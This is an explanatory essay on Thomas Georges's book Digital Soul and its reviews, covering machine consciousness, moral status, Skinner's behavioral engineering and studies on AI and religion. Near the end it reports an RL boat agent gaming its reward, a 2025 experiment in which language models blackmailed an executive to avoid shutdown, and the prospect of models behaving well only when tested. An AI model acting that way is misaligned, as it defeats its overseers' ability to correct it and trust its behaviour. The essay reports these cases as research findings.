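# Thomas M. Georges's Digital Soul on intelligent machines and human values

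## What is Digital Soul, and how was it received?

*Digital Soul: Intelligent Machines and Human Values* (2003) is a popular book about artificial intelligence by Thomas M. Georges, a retired research scientist for the US government. According to reviewers, Georges expected people to build machines that think, and perhaps feel, fairly soon, and argued that such machines would unsettle common beliefs about human uniqueness, freedom, God and morality. He wanted the public to use reason, rather than religion, to work out a set of values before the machines were built.

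The available sources quote little of the book directly. The Open Library catalogue reproduces its first sentence, in which Georges remarks that "just about everyone has an opinion" on the chances of creating artificial minds and artificial life. Clay Evans's newspaper review, *Some soup for the 'Digital Soul'*, quotes several questions from the preface and a few phrases. Every other claim about Georges's argument comes from the publisher's description or from reviewers' summaries, which condense the argument and sometimes caricature it.

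### The author and the editions

Georges, born in 1938, earned a doctorate in engineering at the University of Colorado and worked at the US Department of Commerce's laboratories in Boulder from 1963 to 2000, first at the National Bureau of Standards and finally at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. These details come from *Thomas Georges*, a biographical note published by Coast to Coast AM, an American late-night radio show, when he was a guest. He studied how radio waves travel, how sound moves through air and sea, and the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere. In his last post he studied the ocean with over-the-horizon radar, which bounces radio signals off the ionosphere to reach past the curve of the Earth. He wrote or co-wrote more than 100 publications on these subjects, and the note mentions no research on AI.

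The publisher calls Georges a physicist and an award-winning science writer. Max Hocutt, in a hostile 2003 review titled *Digital Soul*, calls him a retired electrical engineer. Either description fits, since Georges has an engineering doctorate and spent 37 years in atmospheric and ocean research. He came to AI from outside the field, though Evans credited him with a "solid grasp" of it.

Westview Press published the hardcover in March 2003 at $26, with 285 numbered pages, including six of references. A paperback followed in October 2004, and the publisher's catalogue now lists it under Basic Books, along with an ebook. The catalogue describes the book as an introduction for readers with "little or no technical background". Coast to Coast AM also describes it as aimed at ordinary people who want a say in how AI develops, rather than experts.

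### What the book covers

According to the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly*, Georges spends the first half of *Digital Soul* on the idea of machine intelligence, then on consciousness, emotions, neurosis and moral awareness. In the second half he discusses what intelligent machines would do to society, including whether they might take over the world. The publisher's description adds the possibility that people and machines will merge into a single "biomechanical" race. Evans reports that Georges hoped for a symbiosis, a lasting partnership in which people and intelligent machines depend on each other.

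Evans calls Georges an unabashed evolutionist and humanist. The position behind both labels is naturalism, the view that minds and values belong to the natural world and can be explained without souls or gods. Naturalism makes a thinking machine easier to believe in, because a machine would not need a soul to think. It does not prove that anyone can build one, since a naturalist may still hold that minds depend on something special about living brains.

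Consciousness means having experiences, which is different from being intelligent. A thermostat reacts to cold but, on most people's view, doesn't feel it, and a chess program might beat every human player without having any inner life. The distinction matters because it may affect whether a machine has moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake and can be wronged. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas smashing a parked car wrongs its owner. If a machine had moral status, switching it off could wrong the machine, and one of the preface questions that Evans copied is whether disconnecting a conscious machine could count as murder.

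Scholars disagree about what would give a machine moral status. In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) reviewed 294 academic books, articles and papers on the subject and found that scholars most often appeal to consciousness or to sentience, the capacity for good and bad experiences. Others have proposed autonomy, rationality, self-control, dignity or the ability to reason morally. Georges therefore takes the most common approach when he moves from intelligence to consciousness and emotion, and from there to rights.

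The last term is machine ethics, the study of how machines could act ethically. Many writers also use it for what people owe to machines. The two topics are closely linked in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, for example, covers moral status, machine ethics and responsibility in a single section. Georges took up both topics. The publisher's description includes the question of whether feeling machines would be entitled to rights, and the preface also covers their responsibilities.

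### Georges's sources, and the machines of his day

Georges built the book largely out of other people's popular writing. According to *Publishers Weekly*, the first half draws heavily on Alan Turing, Marvin Minsky, Douglas Hofstadter and Roger Penrose. Turing, a British mathematician, proposed testing a machine by whether a questioner could tell its answers from a person's. Minsky helped propose the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, from which many people date the field of AI. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and Penrose is a mathematician.

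Georges's sources include at least one serious opponent of machine minds, Penrose. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argued that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce, whereas Minsky wrote in 1991 that some machines were "already potentially more conscious than are people". Neither *Publishers Weekly* nor Evans discusses how well Georges answered Penrose.

*Publishers Weekly* names the astronomer Carl Sagan, the biologist Richard Dawkins and "several magazine articles" as sources for the book's second half, which is a thin basis for forecasts about the future of society. Evans adds B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who explained behavior by the rewards and surroundings that shape it. Both reviewers mention frequent references to science fiction, including *Star Trek*.

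Each of the machines Georges could point to did only the task it was built for. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by three and a half points to two and a half in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second. Hocutt reports that Georges took victories at chess, along with programs that outdid physicians at diagnosis, as proof that machines were already smarter than people. These successes showed only that machines could outperform people at particular tasks.

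The National Academies' *Digital People* (2004), another popular book of the time, gives a sense of what counted as progress. Its example of a better artificial being is Sony's QRIO robot, whose speech improved greatly after engineers added a third chip. The same passage suggests that truly high machine intelligence might first require a deeper understanding of the human brain. Nobody in 2003 could hold a long, open-ended conversation with a computer, so a general reader had to take most of Georges's premise on trust.

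### What the reviewers thought

The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer said Georges treats his questions "thoroughly, if derivatively". The reviewer thought the book essentially summarized ideas about the power of machines that most people already held, with illustrations from popular culture, but valued its wide coverage and plain prose.

Evans, writing for the Scripps Howard newspaper group, liked the book more. He called it enjoyable, accessible and thought-provoking. He too found the ideas "mostly not original", but thought Georges had woven them together entertainingly. He expected some of the book's answers to disturb readers, and doubted that many would follow Georges all the way to his conclusions.

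One verdict treats the book as a summary of what everybody believes and the other as shocking, mostly because they are about different parts of it. The *Publishers Weekly* notice covers machines and leaves out Georges's opinions on religion and personal responsibility. Evans locates the shock where Georges "strays" from intelligent machines into human values, and mentions Georges's attacks on blind religious belief and on scientists who disclaim responsibility for how others use their discoveries. Evans found this candour refreshing in a book for a popular audience.

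The charge of unoriginality is well supported. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, traces the idea that robots could have a moral claim on humans to Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and includes a Humanity League that protests their treatment. Michael Scriven imagined future "Societies for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots" in the proceedings of a New York University philosophy conference, published in 1960. In 1964, the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that the civil rights of robots might become a problem much faster than anyone then expected.

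Even the theme in Georges's subtitle had a precedent. According to *Machine Ethics*, a later article on the field, Mitchell Waldrop called in *AI Magazine* in 1987 for careful thought about the values that intelligent machines would embody, whether or not their programmers had intended them. Waldrop also suggested that trying to make computers intelligent would push people to re-examine their own ideas of right and wrong. This is very close to the argument Georges made sixteen years later.

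A lack of new ideas is a smaller fault in an introduction for lay readers than in a research monograph, and neither *Publishers Weekly* nor Evans treated it as a reason to avoid the book. Hocutt objected instead to Georges's politics. The last review, Wendy Robinson's three-page *Book Review* (2008), appeared in the *International Journal of Computational Intelligence and Applications* five years after the hardcover.

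### Did later writers use it?

The book appeared shortly before a surge of work on ethics and machines. According to *Machine Ethics*, researchers presented early work on the field's theoretical foundations at a 2004 workshop of the main American AI association, which held a workshop devoted to the subject the following year. Harris and Anthis found that the number of publications on what people might owe to machines was rising exponentially.

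Apart from Robinson's review, no known academic work cites *Digital Soul*, including work on robot rights, machine consciousness and machine ethics. Georges's name does not appear in the bibliographies of Harris and Anthis's review or Harris's history, the first places one would look.

Both works draw on wide searches, but the searches had limits that matter for a book like *Digital Soul*. In August and September 2020, Harris and Anthis searched four scientific databases and Google Scholar for phrases such as "robot rights" and "moral patient", and screened 2,692 results, including some duplicates. They kept academic books, articles and conference papers, and left out anything that mentioned the subject only briefly. David Gunkel's *Robot Rights* (2018) was the only book they found that was entirely about the moral consideration of artificial entities. Harris then started from that collection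 and checked the reference lists of important publications and the later works that cited them. He too preferred academic formats and authors who discussed the question in some depth.

Harris warns against reading too much into a missing citation. An author may forget an influence, or may leave out a work that overlaps with his own because academic publishing rewards novelty. Harris gives the example of Mark Coeckelbergh and Johnny Hartz Søraker, who both developed "relational" accounts of what people owe to machines in the same philosophy department at the University of Twente without citing each other.

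Such gaps are common in this literature. Harris found that researchers on AI rights have often seemed unaware of colleagues with overlapping interests. In 2007, for example, Steve Petersen published a paper on the ethics of robot servitude and called the topic "strangely neglected". He had missed most of the earlier writing on legal rights for machines, and whole bodies of work in transhumanism (the movement to enhance humans through technology) and information ethics.

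People who raised the question early could also expect mockery. Sohail Inayatullah, who co-wrote the article "The Rights of Robots" in 1988, recalled in 2001 that it was the most ridiculed thing he had ever written. Pakistani colleagues mocked him for worrying about robots when they themselves lacked human rights, and the futurist Hazel Henderson said she would happily join an internet discussion group as long as nobody discussed the rights of robots.

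By 2020, attitudes had changed among scholars who wrote about giving machines moral consideration. Harris and Anthis scored each author's position from 1 (forceful opposition) to 5 (forceful support). The average across the 192 items they could score was 3.8, though computer scientists and computer engineers averaged only 2.6. The overall average probably overstates support, because their search missed anyone who thought the subject too absurd to mention. It also missed one of the bluntest opponents, Joanna Bryson, whose article "Robots Should Be Slaves" did not contain their search terms.

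## Why did Georges expect thinking machines to change how people see themselves?

Georges opened *Digital Soul* with a list of questions. Several that Evans quoted from the preface concern how people would react on learning that "the club of sentient beings is not as exclusive as they thought", and what would happen to their notions of freedom and dignity and their belief in God. Others concern whether computers can be conscious or have emotions, what rights and responsibilities they would then have, and whether disconnecting a conscious one could lead to a murder charge. According to the publisher's description, Georges also takes up how anyone would tell humans from machines once both could think and feel.

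### Could disconnecting a machine be murder?

Much of Georges's case depends on consciousness, as the question of whether disconnecting a machine could be murder shows. Suppose a hospital has a machine that diagnoses patients better than the doctors do, talks to patients about their treatment, and objects when a technician comes to disconnect it.

If the machine is intelligent but has no experiences, its objection is just more output. Disconnecting it doesn't hurt it or deprive it of anything it could have enjoyed. The technician may still do something terrible, but the victims would be the patients who could die, just as they would be if someone burned down the hospital pharmacy.

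If the machine is conscious and dreads the technician's arrival, disconnecting it could wrong the machine itself, but "murder" may be the wrong word. If the machine's memory survives, someone can switch it on again, which makes disconnection more like general anesthesia than death. Erasing the memory would be closer to killing. Murder in law also means killing a human being, so legislators would have to extend the law before anyone could face the charge. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a review of the scientific and public debate, notes that a right to continued existence might mean something radically different for an AI system than for a person. It also cites warnings that enforcing such rights indiscriminately could endanger humanity.

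The two machines might plead in exactly the same words, so the technician would have to decide whether to give a machine the benefit of the doubt. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults how confident they would want to be that an AI system had experiences before granting it at least some moral consideration. The typical researcher wanted to be 65% confident, and the typical member of the public 67% (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025).

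However, "some moral consideration" is much less than a murder charge. Support for protecting AI systems that have experiences was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to that for protecting businesses. Respondents were more willing to give such systems duties. Strong majorities said the systems should be accountable for their actions and treat others well, while civil and political rights, such as voting, were among the least popular proposals.

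### The argument behind the questions

Evans does not set out Georges's reasoning step by step, but the preface questions suggest an argument like this:

1. People think they are special because only they reason, feel and judge morally.
2. Machines could do these things too.
3. So people must revise the belief that they are special.

"Must" here could mean that people will change their minds or that they should. Someone might give up the belief for a bad reason, such as flattery from a chatbot, or keep it despite excellent evidence against it. Surveys and experiments can test only the prediction that people will change their minds. Georges appears to have meant "must" in both senses. He expected machines to unsettle people, and Evans quotes his phrase "inflated concepts of freedom and human dignity", which implies that some unsettling would be deserved.

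The first premise is true of only some people. An essay in Aeon on artificial souls recalls that Plato thought the soul immortal, and separable from the body, because it can reason. A reasoning machine would pose a problem for anyone who agrees with him. Aristotle thought the soul is what animates a body, so plants and animals have souls too. On that view, a machine that isn't alive has no soul, however well it reasons. Many religious people would say humans matter because God made them, and no machine could show otherwise.

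Feeling is a weak basis for human uniqueness, since most people already accept that dogs feel pain. A conscious machine would also show that people can manufacture a being that feels.

Freedom is harder to assess. A machine that weighs its options and picks one does so through physical causes that an engineer could in principle trace. Some readers will conclude that choosing is never more than this and that people aren't free either, while others will say that both the machine and people are free in the only sense worth having. Georges seems closer to the first view, but the example of the machine doesn't show which view is right. Even a machine that nobody could predict wouldn't help much to decide between them. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, remarked that people sometimes credit a computer with free will when its program includes a random element, though he would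 not have used the phrase himself.

### Could a machine think and feel?

Georges's best support comes from Turing's reply to the objection that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gave to people but not to animals or machines. Turing rejected the premise, but he also answered in theological terms. He argued that the objection limits God's power, because an omnipotent God could surely give a soul to an elephant if its brain were good enough, and the same goes for a machine. He added that people who built such a machine would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children.

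Turing quickly dismissed what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful and so one should hope they are impossible. He thought it needed consolation more than refutation, but he took the psychology behind it seriously. People like to believe that they are superior to the rest of creation, he wrote, and intellectuals may feel this most strongly because they value thinking most highly. Georges expected machines to come as a shock because he thought people had this same feeling of superiority.

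Turing also suggested why many people are confident that machines will never be kind, fall in love or tell right from wrong. He thought that people have seen thousands of machines, nearly all ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and assume that every possible machine must be like that. This is a good reply to anyone who judges future machines by those of 2003, but it does not show that a machine could feel.

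Turing's main opponent on feeling was Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, since the only sure way to know would be to be that person. In practice, he said, people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined questioning the machine about its sonnet, as an oral examiner might, and thought that if its answers were good enough, people should extend the convention to it.

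The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from his 1980 article *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, directly challenges that reply. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook and receives questions written in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out other characters and passes them back. To people outside, the answers look like a native speaker's. Yet the person understands none of it, and a computer running the same program has nothing the person lacks. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

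Critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rules and paper. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rulebook, work outdoors and still not understand a word. Many critics still disagreed, because they thought a memorized program might amount to a second mind in the same head. The thought experiment is most useful against Turing's suggestion that we extend to machines the courtesy of assuming they think, as we do with other people. The questioner knows how the machine produces its answers, and so has a reason to doubt it that does not apply to other people. The thought experiment does not support belief in souls, because Searle thought that brains cause minds and are themselves a kind of machine.

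Searle holds a view called biological naturalism, that consciousness depends on properties of living things. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a version of it in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. The same software can run on different computers, but Seth argues that what a brain does can't be separated from what it is. Some neurons, for instance, appear to fire to clear the waste products of their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. He also points out that simulating a thing doesn't usually create it. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness were a computation, which is the point in dispute.

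Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument and that his view is a minority one. But because his view is naturalist, a reader can agree with Georges that souls don't exist and still deny that a digital computer will ever feel anything. Seth even draws the opposite lesson to Georges's. He fears that people who confuse themselves with their machines will underestimate themselves.

### Whom would a thinking machine persuade?

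A committed naturalist already believes that a physical object can think and feel, because people are physical objects that do. For the naturalist, a conscious machine would settle the narrower question of whether consciousness needs living tissue. The machine might make naturalism more vivid, but it would not be the naturalist's reason for believing it.

Someone who believes in souls can keep that belief when faced with a thinking machine by saying that it imitates feeling without having any. Nothing the machine does can disprove this, because nobody can observe another being's experiences. The believer can also accept Turing's suggestion that God gave the machine a soul. A thinking machine should most trouble believers whose evidence for the soul was a list of things no machine could do. That group may be large, but it is much smaller than the whole public that Georges hoped to reach.

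### Has AI changed what people think makes them human?

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested something close to Georges's prediction in a series of experiments. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they listed 20 human traits. Ten were shared with AI, such as using logic and language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, including having beliefs, being moral, feeling love and having a sense of humor. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans higher than AI on all 20 traits, but the gap was small for the shared traits and large for the rest.

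The researchers then split about 800 people into two groups. One read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone rated how essential each trait is to being human, and those who had read about AI gave the distinctively human traits higher ratings. In another experiment, telling participants that AI was improving had the same effect.

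Learning about AI changed how people described human nature, as Georges expected, but it didn't make them more modest about it. They put more weight on whatever machines still seemed to lack. To the researchers' surprise, they also considered the traits they shared with AI, such as logic, just as human as before.

According to Santoro and Monin's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, nearly 5,000 people took part in four experiments in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public. The experiments measured ratings just after a short prompt, so the results may reveal little about people who have used chatbots every day for years. Santoro and Monin wonder what will happen as people come to see more traits as shared by humans and machines. A chatbot can already tell jokes and keep up a personality, but no performance can show that it feels love,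 so people could defend that trait as uniquely human indefinitely.

A more recent poll suggests that people may worry most about losing their sense of purpose. Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed Americans in May 2026 for *Human Purpose in Peril* and found that 64% thought AI would undermine people's sense of purpose and meaning by replacing them in most tasks. The other 36% chose the opposite statement, that freedom from routine tasks would help people find greater meaning. The pollsters describe their sample as US adults in some places and as adult users of language models in others, so the exact percentages call for some caution. AI could cause this kind of distress without being conscious, because people can lose their vocations to machines that feel nothing.

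### Does automation weaken religious belief?

Researchers have also studied Georges's question about God. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) combined one experiment with four studies that followed people or places over time.

The researchers first compared 68 countries between 2006 and 2019, using a survey question on whether religion was an important part of daily life. In countries with many industrial robots, religiosity fell by about 3% a decade, while in countries with few it hardly changed. The pattern held after they allowed for national wealth, mobile phones and access to electricity. Among 110 US metropolitan areas, religiosity also fell by about 3% a decade in those where robot numbers grew fastest.

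The third study followed New Zealanders from 2009 to 2020 and used the importance of programming in a person's job as a stand-in for exposure to AI. People one standard deviation above the average had 45% lower odds of believing in God, but programmers may differ from other people in many ways. The researchers then looked at 5,542 people who had answered at least six times, and separated differences between people from changes within the same person. The odds were only about 7% lower for people whose jobs put more importance on programming, and about 2% lower when programming became more important in the same person's job. In the fourth study, 238 employees of an Indonesian food manufacturer answered surveys over three weeks. Those who used AI more at work reported somewhat weaker religiosity a week later, after accounting for how religious they were at the start.

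The experiment matters because these four studies cannot rule out some other cause. The researchers had 1,371 people read about three advances in either AI or ordinary science. The AI group read about ChatGPT, for example, and the science group about a brain area involved in sign language. Participants then rated how far each passage strengthened their religious conviction or made them feel closer to God. Scores were 0.71 points lower for AI on a seven-point scale, and 1.05 points lower among religious participants. But the experiment had no neutral passage for comparison, so part of the gap could come from science strengthening faith. One of the science texts explained photosynthesis, for example, which a believer might find inspiring.

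If automation does weaken religion, it may not be for the reason Georges gives. Jackson and colleagues propose that people pray less when technology can cure illness, predict the weather and solve other problems they used to take to God. In the experiment, participants associated AI less with the laws of nature, and this accounted for the difference. The researchers did not test whether participants had concluded that machines have minds, and an industrial welding robot is unlikely to suggest that. They also expect that religion might survive as a source of moral guidance, since people generally dislike leaving moral decisions to machines. Their later paper, *Exposure to robot preachers undermines religious commitment* (2023), deals with machines that take over a religious role directly.

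### Do people think AI is conscious?

Most AI researchers and members of the public don't think current AI systems have experiences, though they expect this to change. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the typical AI researcher put the chance that any AI system already had experiences at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's figures were 5%, 30% and 60%. The survey is from May 2024, which is old for this subject. The review *AI and Consciousness* reports that the public has since become readier to see current systems as conscious, though still much less so than living things. According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), experts mainly hold either that today's chatbots are not conscious or that the evidence is inconclusive.

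In the 2024 survey, most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Among researchers, no task on the list drew majority agreement. The public's view bears directly on Georges's prediction, because as AI systems take on such work, people who hold it will have to decide either that the machines feel something or that the work never required feeling. If they decide the work never required it, they can admire the machines and still believe that only humans and other animals are conscious.

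Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century educated people would talk of machines thinking without expecting an argument. He was early by a couple of decades, but few people would now deny that a machine can reason. But a mathematical proof is equally valid whether or not the system that found it experienced anything, so we can't tell from even a brilliant proof whether the system is conscious.

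That question has become a practical dispute. Dreksler and colleagues note that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has begun to assess whether AI systems might have welfare that needs protecting. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called research of this kind "premature, and frankly dangerous" in 2025. Seth sees a danger that people who grant rights to AI systems may lose the ability to turn them off, even when the systems act against human interests. People would have given up that control for no good reason if the systems felt nothing. Seth thinks conscious systems arguably should have rights, but people would still have to weigh the danger against the systems' suffering.

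## What did Georges want human values to rest on, and who would decide?

Georges wanted values to rest on reason rather than religion, and Evans reports that Georges quoted Richard Dawkins's objection that religion "teaches us to be satisfied with not understanding the world". Most of what we know about his replacement for religion comes from a review by Max Hocutt, who says Georges called for "behavioral engineering" of the kind B. F. Skinner had envisaged and for a new "science of values". Hocutt puts both phrases in quotation marks, which suggests they are Georges's own. Neither reviewer gives an example of a question that the new science would be used to answer, so the best guide to the idea is Skinner's work.

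### What Skinner proposed

If a rat gets food whenever it presses a lever, it presses the lever more often, and Skinner called the food a positive reinforcer. Skinner (1971) applied this idea to whole societies in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*. He thought people credit and blame an "autonomous man", an inner agent who chooses freely, when a person's surroundings and history of rewards explain the choice.

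Skinner complained that people who dislike punishment are too timid about what to use instead, preferring gentle methods that leave the credit with the person who changes. Socrates, for example, claimed to draw a geometrical proof out of an uneducated slave boy who had known it all along. Skinner replied that the boy learned nothing, since there was no evidence that he could have gone through the proof alone. A teacher who claims only to guide a pupil's natural growth still controls the pupil when she chooses the books. Rousseau hoped to make children depend on things rather than on people, but a child who gets to school by watching the clock depends on both the clock and whoever taught him to watch it.

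Skinner argued that even reasoning with someone is a form of control. Suppose a child is using a knife dangerously. A parent can take the knife away, spank the child, or explain why one should never cut toward oneself. Skinner said the explanation works only because of a great deal of earlier training in following instructions, even though it seems to appeal to the child's own mind. He concluded that refusing to recognize such influences makes them easier to misuse.

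Skinner was right that upbringing shapes much of what people value, but he played down the difference between explaining a rule to children and rewarding them for obeying it. That difference matters to anyone worried about freedom, because a child who hears the reason for a rule can later test it, while a sweet gives the child no reason to test. A child told why not to cut toward himself, for example, may notice that cooks peel apples that way all the time.

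Skinner's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* stayed on the *New York Times* best-seller list for 18 weeks, according to EBSCO. Time's *Skinner's Utopia* summed up its message as people can no longer afford freedom. In a 1971 essay on chomsky.info, the linguist Noam Chomsky quoted Skinner's assurance that "the outlines of a technology are already clear" and asked what anyone had demonstrated. But Skinner also admitted that the science was "not yet ready to solve all our problems", as quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 9*, a page of quotations from across the book. He also suggested improving practices piecemeal rather than designing a whole culture at once.

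### Responsibility without blame

Evans quotes Georges questioning people's "ideas of personal responsibility, crime and punishment", which fits Skinner's outlook. But this seems to clash with Georges's attack on scientists who want no limits on their research and disclaim responsibility for its uses, because it is hard to see how scientists could have any responsibility if personal responsibility is a confused idea.

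Skinner's book suggests how Georges could consistently demand responsibility from scientists while doubting that criminals deserve to suffer. Skinner did not think people deserve blame in the traditional sense, but he objected to teachers and therapists who claim only to guide and then escape responsibility when things go wrong. Those who decide what a child will depend on, he wrote, cannot "disclaim responsibility for the results". On this view, the point of holding people responsible is to affect future conduct. Holding a weapons designer answerable may make the next designer more careful, whether or not the first could have chosen otherwise. Neither reviewer says whether Georges argued this way.

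Such a policy works best when the scientist can foresee the use, as a bomb designer can. A mathematician who proves a theorem about prime numbers is unlikely to know that decades later it will help protect both bank transfers and criminals' messages.

### Hocutt's account of machine rule

By Hocutt's account, Georges thinks machines are taking over and that this is fine. In his view, they keep getting smarter and may one day end war, starvation, overpopulation, environmental damage, bad government, bad schooling, and the mistreatment of minorities and women. He accepts that technology has sometimes done harm, as the atomic bomb did, but thinks the only cure is more advanced technology. He would rely on engineers because he thinks philosophers are out of touch, theologians peddle harmful myths, and politicians play to a gullible public. Altruistic engineers, free of ego because they know the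 self is unreal, would collect the relevant information and write programs that pursue morally correct ends.

The one remaining worry is that machines might develop ends of their own. But in Hocutt's account, Georges considers machine rule inevitable and resistance futile, so people must adapt. The purpose of the science of values would be to find a way to live with the machines rather than to control them. People would enter a symbiosis with them, even if that meant submitting to the machines' will. This would require radically changing human nature and replacing unlimited democracy with authoritarian control. In the distant future, an improved human species and its machines would merge into "a kind of cosmic brain" that served a cosmic good instead of humanity's misguided interests.

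Hocutt offers almost no explicit argument against any of this. He exaggerates, mocks, and ends by remarking that these are the book's claims. His other work helps to explain what bothered him. He was neither religious in his ethics nor hostile to Skinner. According to *Max Hocutt*, a note from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, he edited the journal *Behavior and Philosophy* and is one of only two philosophers whom Skinner mentions in his autobiography. In *Grounded Ethics*, published three years before the review, Hocutt argued that moral truth must come from people's desires and their societies' conventions, because no higher reality exists to supply it. He also followed Skinner in holding that people call good whatever reinforces their desires.

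Hocutt shared Georges's naturalism. In *Grounded Ethics*, he judges customs by how well they serve biologically based human needs, so a cosmic good that might override those needs would have no place in his ethics. He directs his sarcasm at the "Master of the Universe" who would write the moral code for everyone else.

### Did Georges contradict himself?

Hocutt's summary includes two apparent contradictions. One is that Georges, according to Hocutt, calls it meaningless to speak of intelligence or compare IQs, yet says machines are already "smarter than we are". Georges could avoid this contradiction by dropping the word "smarter", since everyone can see who won a chess match even if no single scale can rank a person against a computer. But he would then need separate evidence for each job he hoped machines would do, such as running schools or preventing wars.

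Hocutt also reports that Georges dismisses free will as meaningless, yet fears that machines will want to become masters. These claims are compatible, because pursuing a goal doesn't require free will. A chess program protects its queen because losing it makes winning less likely. Similarly, a machine with almost any long-term goal might try to gain money or computing power and prevent people from switching it off, because doing so would help it reach the goal.

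Hocutt adds that machines, like people, remain subject to control by their internal structures and external environments. This is reassuring only if their builders get those structures and environments right. Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcing successful behavior, a method Skinner would have recognized, and they can reinforce the wrong thing. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to learn to finish the race. Instead, the program learned to circle indefinitely in a lagoon, hitting the same targets. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but it outscored human players without completing the course.

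A 2025 experiment by Anthropic came closer to what Georges feared. Researchers gave language models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the models down and was having an affair, and many of the models tried to prevent the shutdown by threatening to expose him. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a real office. Still, the result makes it hard to dismiss the fear as a confusion about free will.

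Skinner also wrote that although an experimenter's apparatus controls the pigeon, we should not overlook "the control exerted by the pigeon", whose behavior determines what the experimenter does next. AI developers are in a similar position when they keep whichever version of a model does best on their tests. A model that behaved well only during testing would be influencing its developers while they thought they were shaping it.

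### Rule by engineers, or an informed public?

Evans describes a much milder book. He thought Georges was ultimately "just arguing" that people should think through the consequences of truly intelligent machines before rushing ahead. Evans also mentions symbiosis, but as something Georges hopes for, and he doesn't mention submission, authoritarian government or rule by engineers.

The little text available supports Evans's view of the book's purpose. Coast to Coast AM describes the aim as helping ordinary readers "make informed decisions" about AI, which would have little point if machine rule were inevitable and engineers were going to decide everything. Georges also wanted limits on scientists, so it would be odd for him to support leaving engineers unchecked.

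Hocutt probably didn't invent the rest, though. His details are specific, and Evans confirms Skinner's influence on Georges, Georges's doubts about freedom and his distance from libertarian politics. Georges may have urged public debate now while speculating about a distant future in which machines govern, and each reviewer may have reported the part that struck him. Only Hocutt accuses Georges of wanting less democracy, and he quotes nothing to support it. Georges does not appear to have published a reply.

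Skinner's readers had the same argument about him. In *B. F. Skinner and the Grand Inquisitor*, Rottschaefer asks whether Skinner resembles the churchman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* who would relieve people of the burden of freedom. Skinner seems to offer control over behavior if people hand responsibility for their lives to a technological elite. Rottschaefer still argues that the offer is worth considering.

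Skinner's own answer to the problem of power focused on the conditions under which controllers act rather than on their character. Elections are one such condition, because officials who can lose their jobs have a reason to treat people well. Behavioral engineering could therefore support democracy, and it gives no reason to rely on engineers being selfless.

Skinner also made a more troubling remark when he said the task was to design a world that its own inhabitants would like, rather than one that would appeal to people today. If the designers also shape what the inhabitants like, the inhabitants' approval is weak evidence that the design is good. Hocutt's complaint about transforming human nature is strongest here, because a population trained to enjoy machine rule would vote for it.

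### Can science supply values?

Skinner used the phrase "science of values" before Georges did. He thought that "good things are positive reinforcers", which would make goodness measurable in a laboratory. Cigarettes are an obvious problem for this view because they reinforce smoking very effectively. Skinner could reply that smoking also has a remote consequence, lung cancer, and he did say that the designer of a culture should make the remote consequences of behavior count. But someone must still decide how to weigh present pleasure against later illness.

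This is a case of the is-ought gap, the objection that facts alone can't establish what anyone should do. The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. *Is Hume's Law a valid argument against empirical bioethics?* quotes John Searle's modern version, that no set of descriptive statements can entail an evaluative statement without at least one evaluative premise.

Imagine a hospital with one donor kidney and two patients who match it. A machine predicts that the kidney would give a 30-year-old 20 extra years of life and a 60-year-old 8. Assume that both predictions are correct. The hospital might consider three rules:

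| Rule | Chance for the 30-year-old | Chance for the 60-year-old | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain the most years | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 14 |
| Weight a lottery by years gained | 71% | 29% | 16.6 |

The coin toss gives both patients an equal chance but gives up six expected years of life. The machine can calculate that loss exactly, but the hospital can't decide from the table alone whether equal chances are worth it. It needs a further premise, such as that it should save as many years as possible, or that people who equally need a kidney have an equal claim to it. Someone also made a value judgment before the machine began, by choosing to count years of life rather than years in good health. Training the machine to copy doctors' past decisions would merely bring in the doctors' priorities.

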